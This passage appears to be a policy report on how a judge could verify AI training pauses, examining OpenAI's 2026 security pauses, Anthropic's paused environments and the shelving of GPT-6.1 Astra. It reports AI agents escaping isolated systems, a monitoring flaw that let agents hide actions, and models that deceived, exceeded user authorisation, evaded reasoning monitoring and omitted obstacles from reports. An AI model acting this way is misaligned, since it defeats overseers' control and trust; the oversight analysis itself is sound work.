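- **Complied** means that the probability of a breach is below 5% and the limit achieved its stated purpose.
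- **Complied in form only** means that the probability is below 5% but the purpose failed, for example because research continued at full speed during a halt on large runs and the halt caused no lasting delay.
- **Breached** means that the probability is above 90%. The judge should state separately how much the company gained, because a run that restarted a day early is much less serious than a secret one.
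- **Cannot tell** covers everything in between, including cases where two reasonable readings of the wording give opposite answers.

A finding of "cannot tell" will be common, and it must not benefit a company that kept poor records. The judge could name the missing records and set a date for producing them. If the company still refuses, a regulator could extend the limit or count the unexplained compute against it.

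### The two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI interrupted parts of its training twice in 2026, both times after its agents reached systems they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August measures, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* followed on 1 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the September announcement, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the later post about the end of the pause.

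| | Pause in deployment-focused training | Hold on the largest planned run | September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the "most capable models" |
| Began | Exact day not given | Exact day not given | 20 September for the run that caused it; the rest later |
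| Ended | After two weeks | 28 August | 1 October |
| OpenAI announced it | 18 August | 18 August | Late September |
| Purpose or condition | Harden research environments and widen monitoring | Gather more evidence of alignment first | Confirm the repair and do more security testing |

These were security pauses, not speed limits. OpenAI stopped work that it could not contain or monitor well enough, and restarted it after making repairs. It did not promise to delay any level of capability. Yet it calls the pauses "pacing" in the title of its August post and in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which also applies the word to withholding a model from release. To meet the definition of pacing used so far, OpenAI would have to show that the pauses delayed capabilities.

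In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and customer products during its two-week pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause covered models "intended for deployment", but OpenAI described the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack as an internal-only research model. OpenAI dealt with that risk separately. Right after the incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access, and then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. A significant number of workloads involving Astra were still waiting on 18 August.

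OpenAI could hardly have breached the two-week pause, because it announced the pause as something it had already done. A judge could only check whether the announcement was true, and would need the job records for those two weeks to do so. The hold on the largest run was closer to a promise, since OpenAI said it would establish more evidence of alignment before restarting it. OpenAI restarted the run ten days later, but it had not said how much evidence would be enough, so a judge has no standard for deciding whether it restarted too soon.

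### Reading the September announcement

The September pause has the most useful wording of the three, but that wording is short and leaves a lot open. In a statement quoted by Business Standard, OpenAI said it had stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" involving its "most capable models".

Reports disagree even on the date of the incident. Business Standard gives 20 September, while a syndicated report on NDTV gives 2 September. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as resuming on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which suggests the 20th is correct. The 2 September date may be a typo that dropped the zero. The difference matters for a finding because an incident on the 2nd would mean that OpenAI waited about three weeks before it stopped its other training.

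The 11 days probably count from when OpenAI stopped the first run. It decided on the wider pause "subsequently", so the other models were paused for less time. If that decision came on 24 September, for example, they would have been idle for a week.

A judge would then have to decide what "most capable models" covers. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra in its system card as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. On 29 September, in the middle of the pause, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. These agents presumably use tools, so the announcement, read literally, would have forbidden them, along with much of what customers were already doing with Astra.

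A narrower reading is more plausible. The danger was in OpenAI's research environments, and when the pause ended, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference". The pause therefore probably never covered customer use. Still, a drafter who copies this sentence into a contract should add the word "internal" or say which products may continue.

The same sentence seems to forbid the security testing that OpenAI made a condition for ending the pause. To test its repairs, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and in November it described continuing this work with its strongest models. If the September tests also used those models, they involved tool-using inference. A sensible judge would treat the condition as an implied exception, but it would be safer to write the exception down and require that nobody train on the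 results, because thousands of escape attempts could be good training material.

It is also unclear whether pre-training stopped and, if so, when it resumed. "All other training" should include pre-training, but the statement about 1 October mentions only reinforcement learning and internal inference. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model that had escaped. It is unclear whether that rules out continuing from a copy saved before the incident, which would preserve nearly all of the work.

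The public learned of the restart on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Judging by OpenAI's announcements, the pause lasted 33 days, three times its real length. OpenAI had promised to meet its conditions before resuming, and it says it did the testing and made repairs. In the quoted announcement, it did not promise to tell anyone when it resumed. A binding pause should require notice before work resumes, so that the judge can first check whether the conditions have been met.

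### Who could check, and what a judge could find

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Any of these people could in principle have checked whether the runs stopped, but none of them is independent of the company.

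Outsiders examined related questions, but none of their work would show whether a training job ran on 25 September. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its understanding of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

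Tests of the models would not show it either. At the industry's recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, 11 days of progress is less than half a point, far below the error in a single measurement. A judge would need the job logs and the dates of the checkpoints. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposed OpenAI guidelines that could help. Developers would keep transcripts of their agents' activity in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later. The guidelines leave out deployment, but they cover reinforcement learning, the part of the record a judge would want most for these pauses.

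OpenAI's posts and the press coverage of them contain no evidence of a breach. This is very weak evidence of compliance, because a company in breach would have published much the same thing. The reports from several news agencies add little, since they rely largely on OpenAI's account.

The better reason to believe OpenAI is that it had little to gain by cheating. It had set the pause itself and could end it at any time, so a secret run would have risked a scandal to save about a week. The starting probability of a breach should therefore be low. It should be much higher for a twelve-month limit imposed by a government, and OpenAI's conduct in September is weak evidence of how it or any other company would behave under one. On the public record, the strict finding for both pauses is "cannot tell", though there is no particular reason for suspicion.

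The September incident raises a question about a different commitment. In August, OpenAI said it expected staff to pause the activity after a highest-priority alert if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. On 20 September, the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI said there had been confusion over whether the run should have stopped. If the alert was of the highest priority, the company missed its own standard by about two hours. That would be a failed safeguard rather than a broken pause, but the incident shows why a judge should test whether a company can stop a run when it means to.

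A court might eventually take over some of this work. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June and later asked a state court to restrict new models until outsiders had checked them. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the request covers training new models, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* says it covers deploying them. An order covering only deployment would not restrict training, experiments or internal use.

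### Whether the pauses slowed OpenAI down

Even if all of OpenAI's research had stopped during both pauses, the lasting delay could not have exceeded about 25 days. If research had continued at half speed, the delay would have been 12 or 13 days. The hold on the largest run and the repairs may have added to this. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for the delays.

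The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers. With a fixed number of chips, the company could do about 17% less of that inference, which over a year is equivalent to losing two months. This is only a rough comparison, because the overhead varies a lot between kinds of work and OpenAI can buy more chips.

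Meanwhile, the models continued to help build their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September between the two pauses, says that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside frontier companies. A speed limit would have had to address this use of models, but a pause to repair network filters did not.

### Anthropic's paused environments

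Anthropic's own interruption was also about security. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the set of tasks and tools a model practises with in this training.

The pause covered only higher-risk environments, so training in the others could continue. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October, so the company's frontier work clearly did not stop, but this would not breach the pause. To find a breach, a judge would need the list of environments that Anthropic considered higher-risk at the time, and evidence that one of them ran during the pause. A list that the company drew up afterwards would be much weaker evidence.

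The measures Anthropic announced in November come much closer to a speed limit, particularly its delay of at least six weeks to the pre-training of its next model. The main difficulty is the baseline, because a judge can measure the delay only from the original starting date, preferably taken from a schedule that Anthropic wrote before it considered slowing down. If the chips for the run would not have been ready for another month anyway, the decision delayed it by only two weeks.

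### GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September, while its frontier training was paused, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and had tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

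The cancellation applied to only one release. OpenAI planned to keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6, so it kept most of the work. It did not say whether it would continue testing the model internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A judge should not count the cancellation as evidence that OpenAI had kept its training pause, because the company could have cancelled a release and continued training, or paused training and gone ahead with a release.

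OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol that autumn. The release did not breach the pauses, which stopped training and internal use, because a finished model can go on sale without either. OpenAI had not announced a ban on releases.

Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. The launch came 47 days after training restarted. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra model. This range doesn't measure how much longer they waited for a given level of capability, because GPT-6.2 Astra may be better than GPT-6.1 Astra would have been, and OpenAI might have launched it in November anyway.

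If OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra on the base it had kept, the model's history could also give direct evidence about the September pause. A judge could ask for the date of every checkpoint between the base and the finished model. Reinforcement learning on any of them after the wider pause took effect and before 1 October would be a breach. An unbroken record showing no such training would be fairly good evidence of compliance, provided an outsider had received the checkpoints' fingerprints at the time.

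The release also shows why a pause needs a stated standard for ending. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. The system card for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, says both new models were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning. It may still have been a clear improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra. Without the numerical bar and both models' scores on the same tests, an outsider can't tell whether the model improved enough or the company accepted more risk.

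OpenAI did not breach its own rules by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra either, despite rating the model "High" for AI self-improvement. Its framework allows such a release once the company judges that it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Under a limit on AI that builds AI, however, the release would have been the most important event of the autumn. The nine-month age rule would have kept the model out of OpenAI's research until well into 2027. The security pauses did not restrict the use of models in research, and they had ended almost seven weeks before the launch. OpenAI said at the launch that many of its employees already used the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which it did not rate High, as their default model for technical work.
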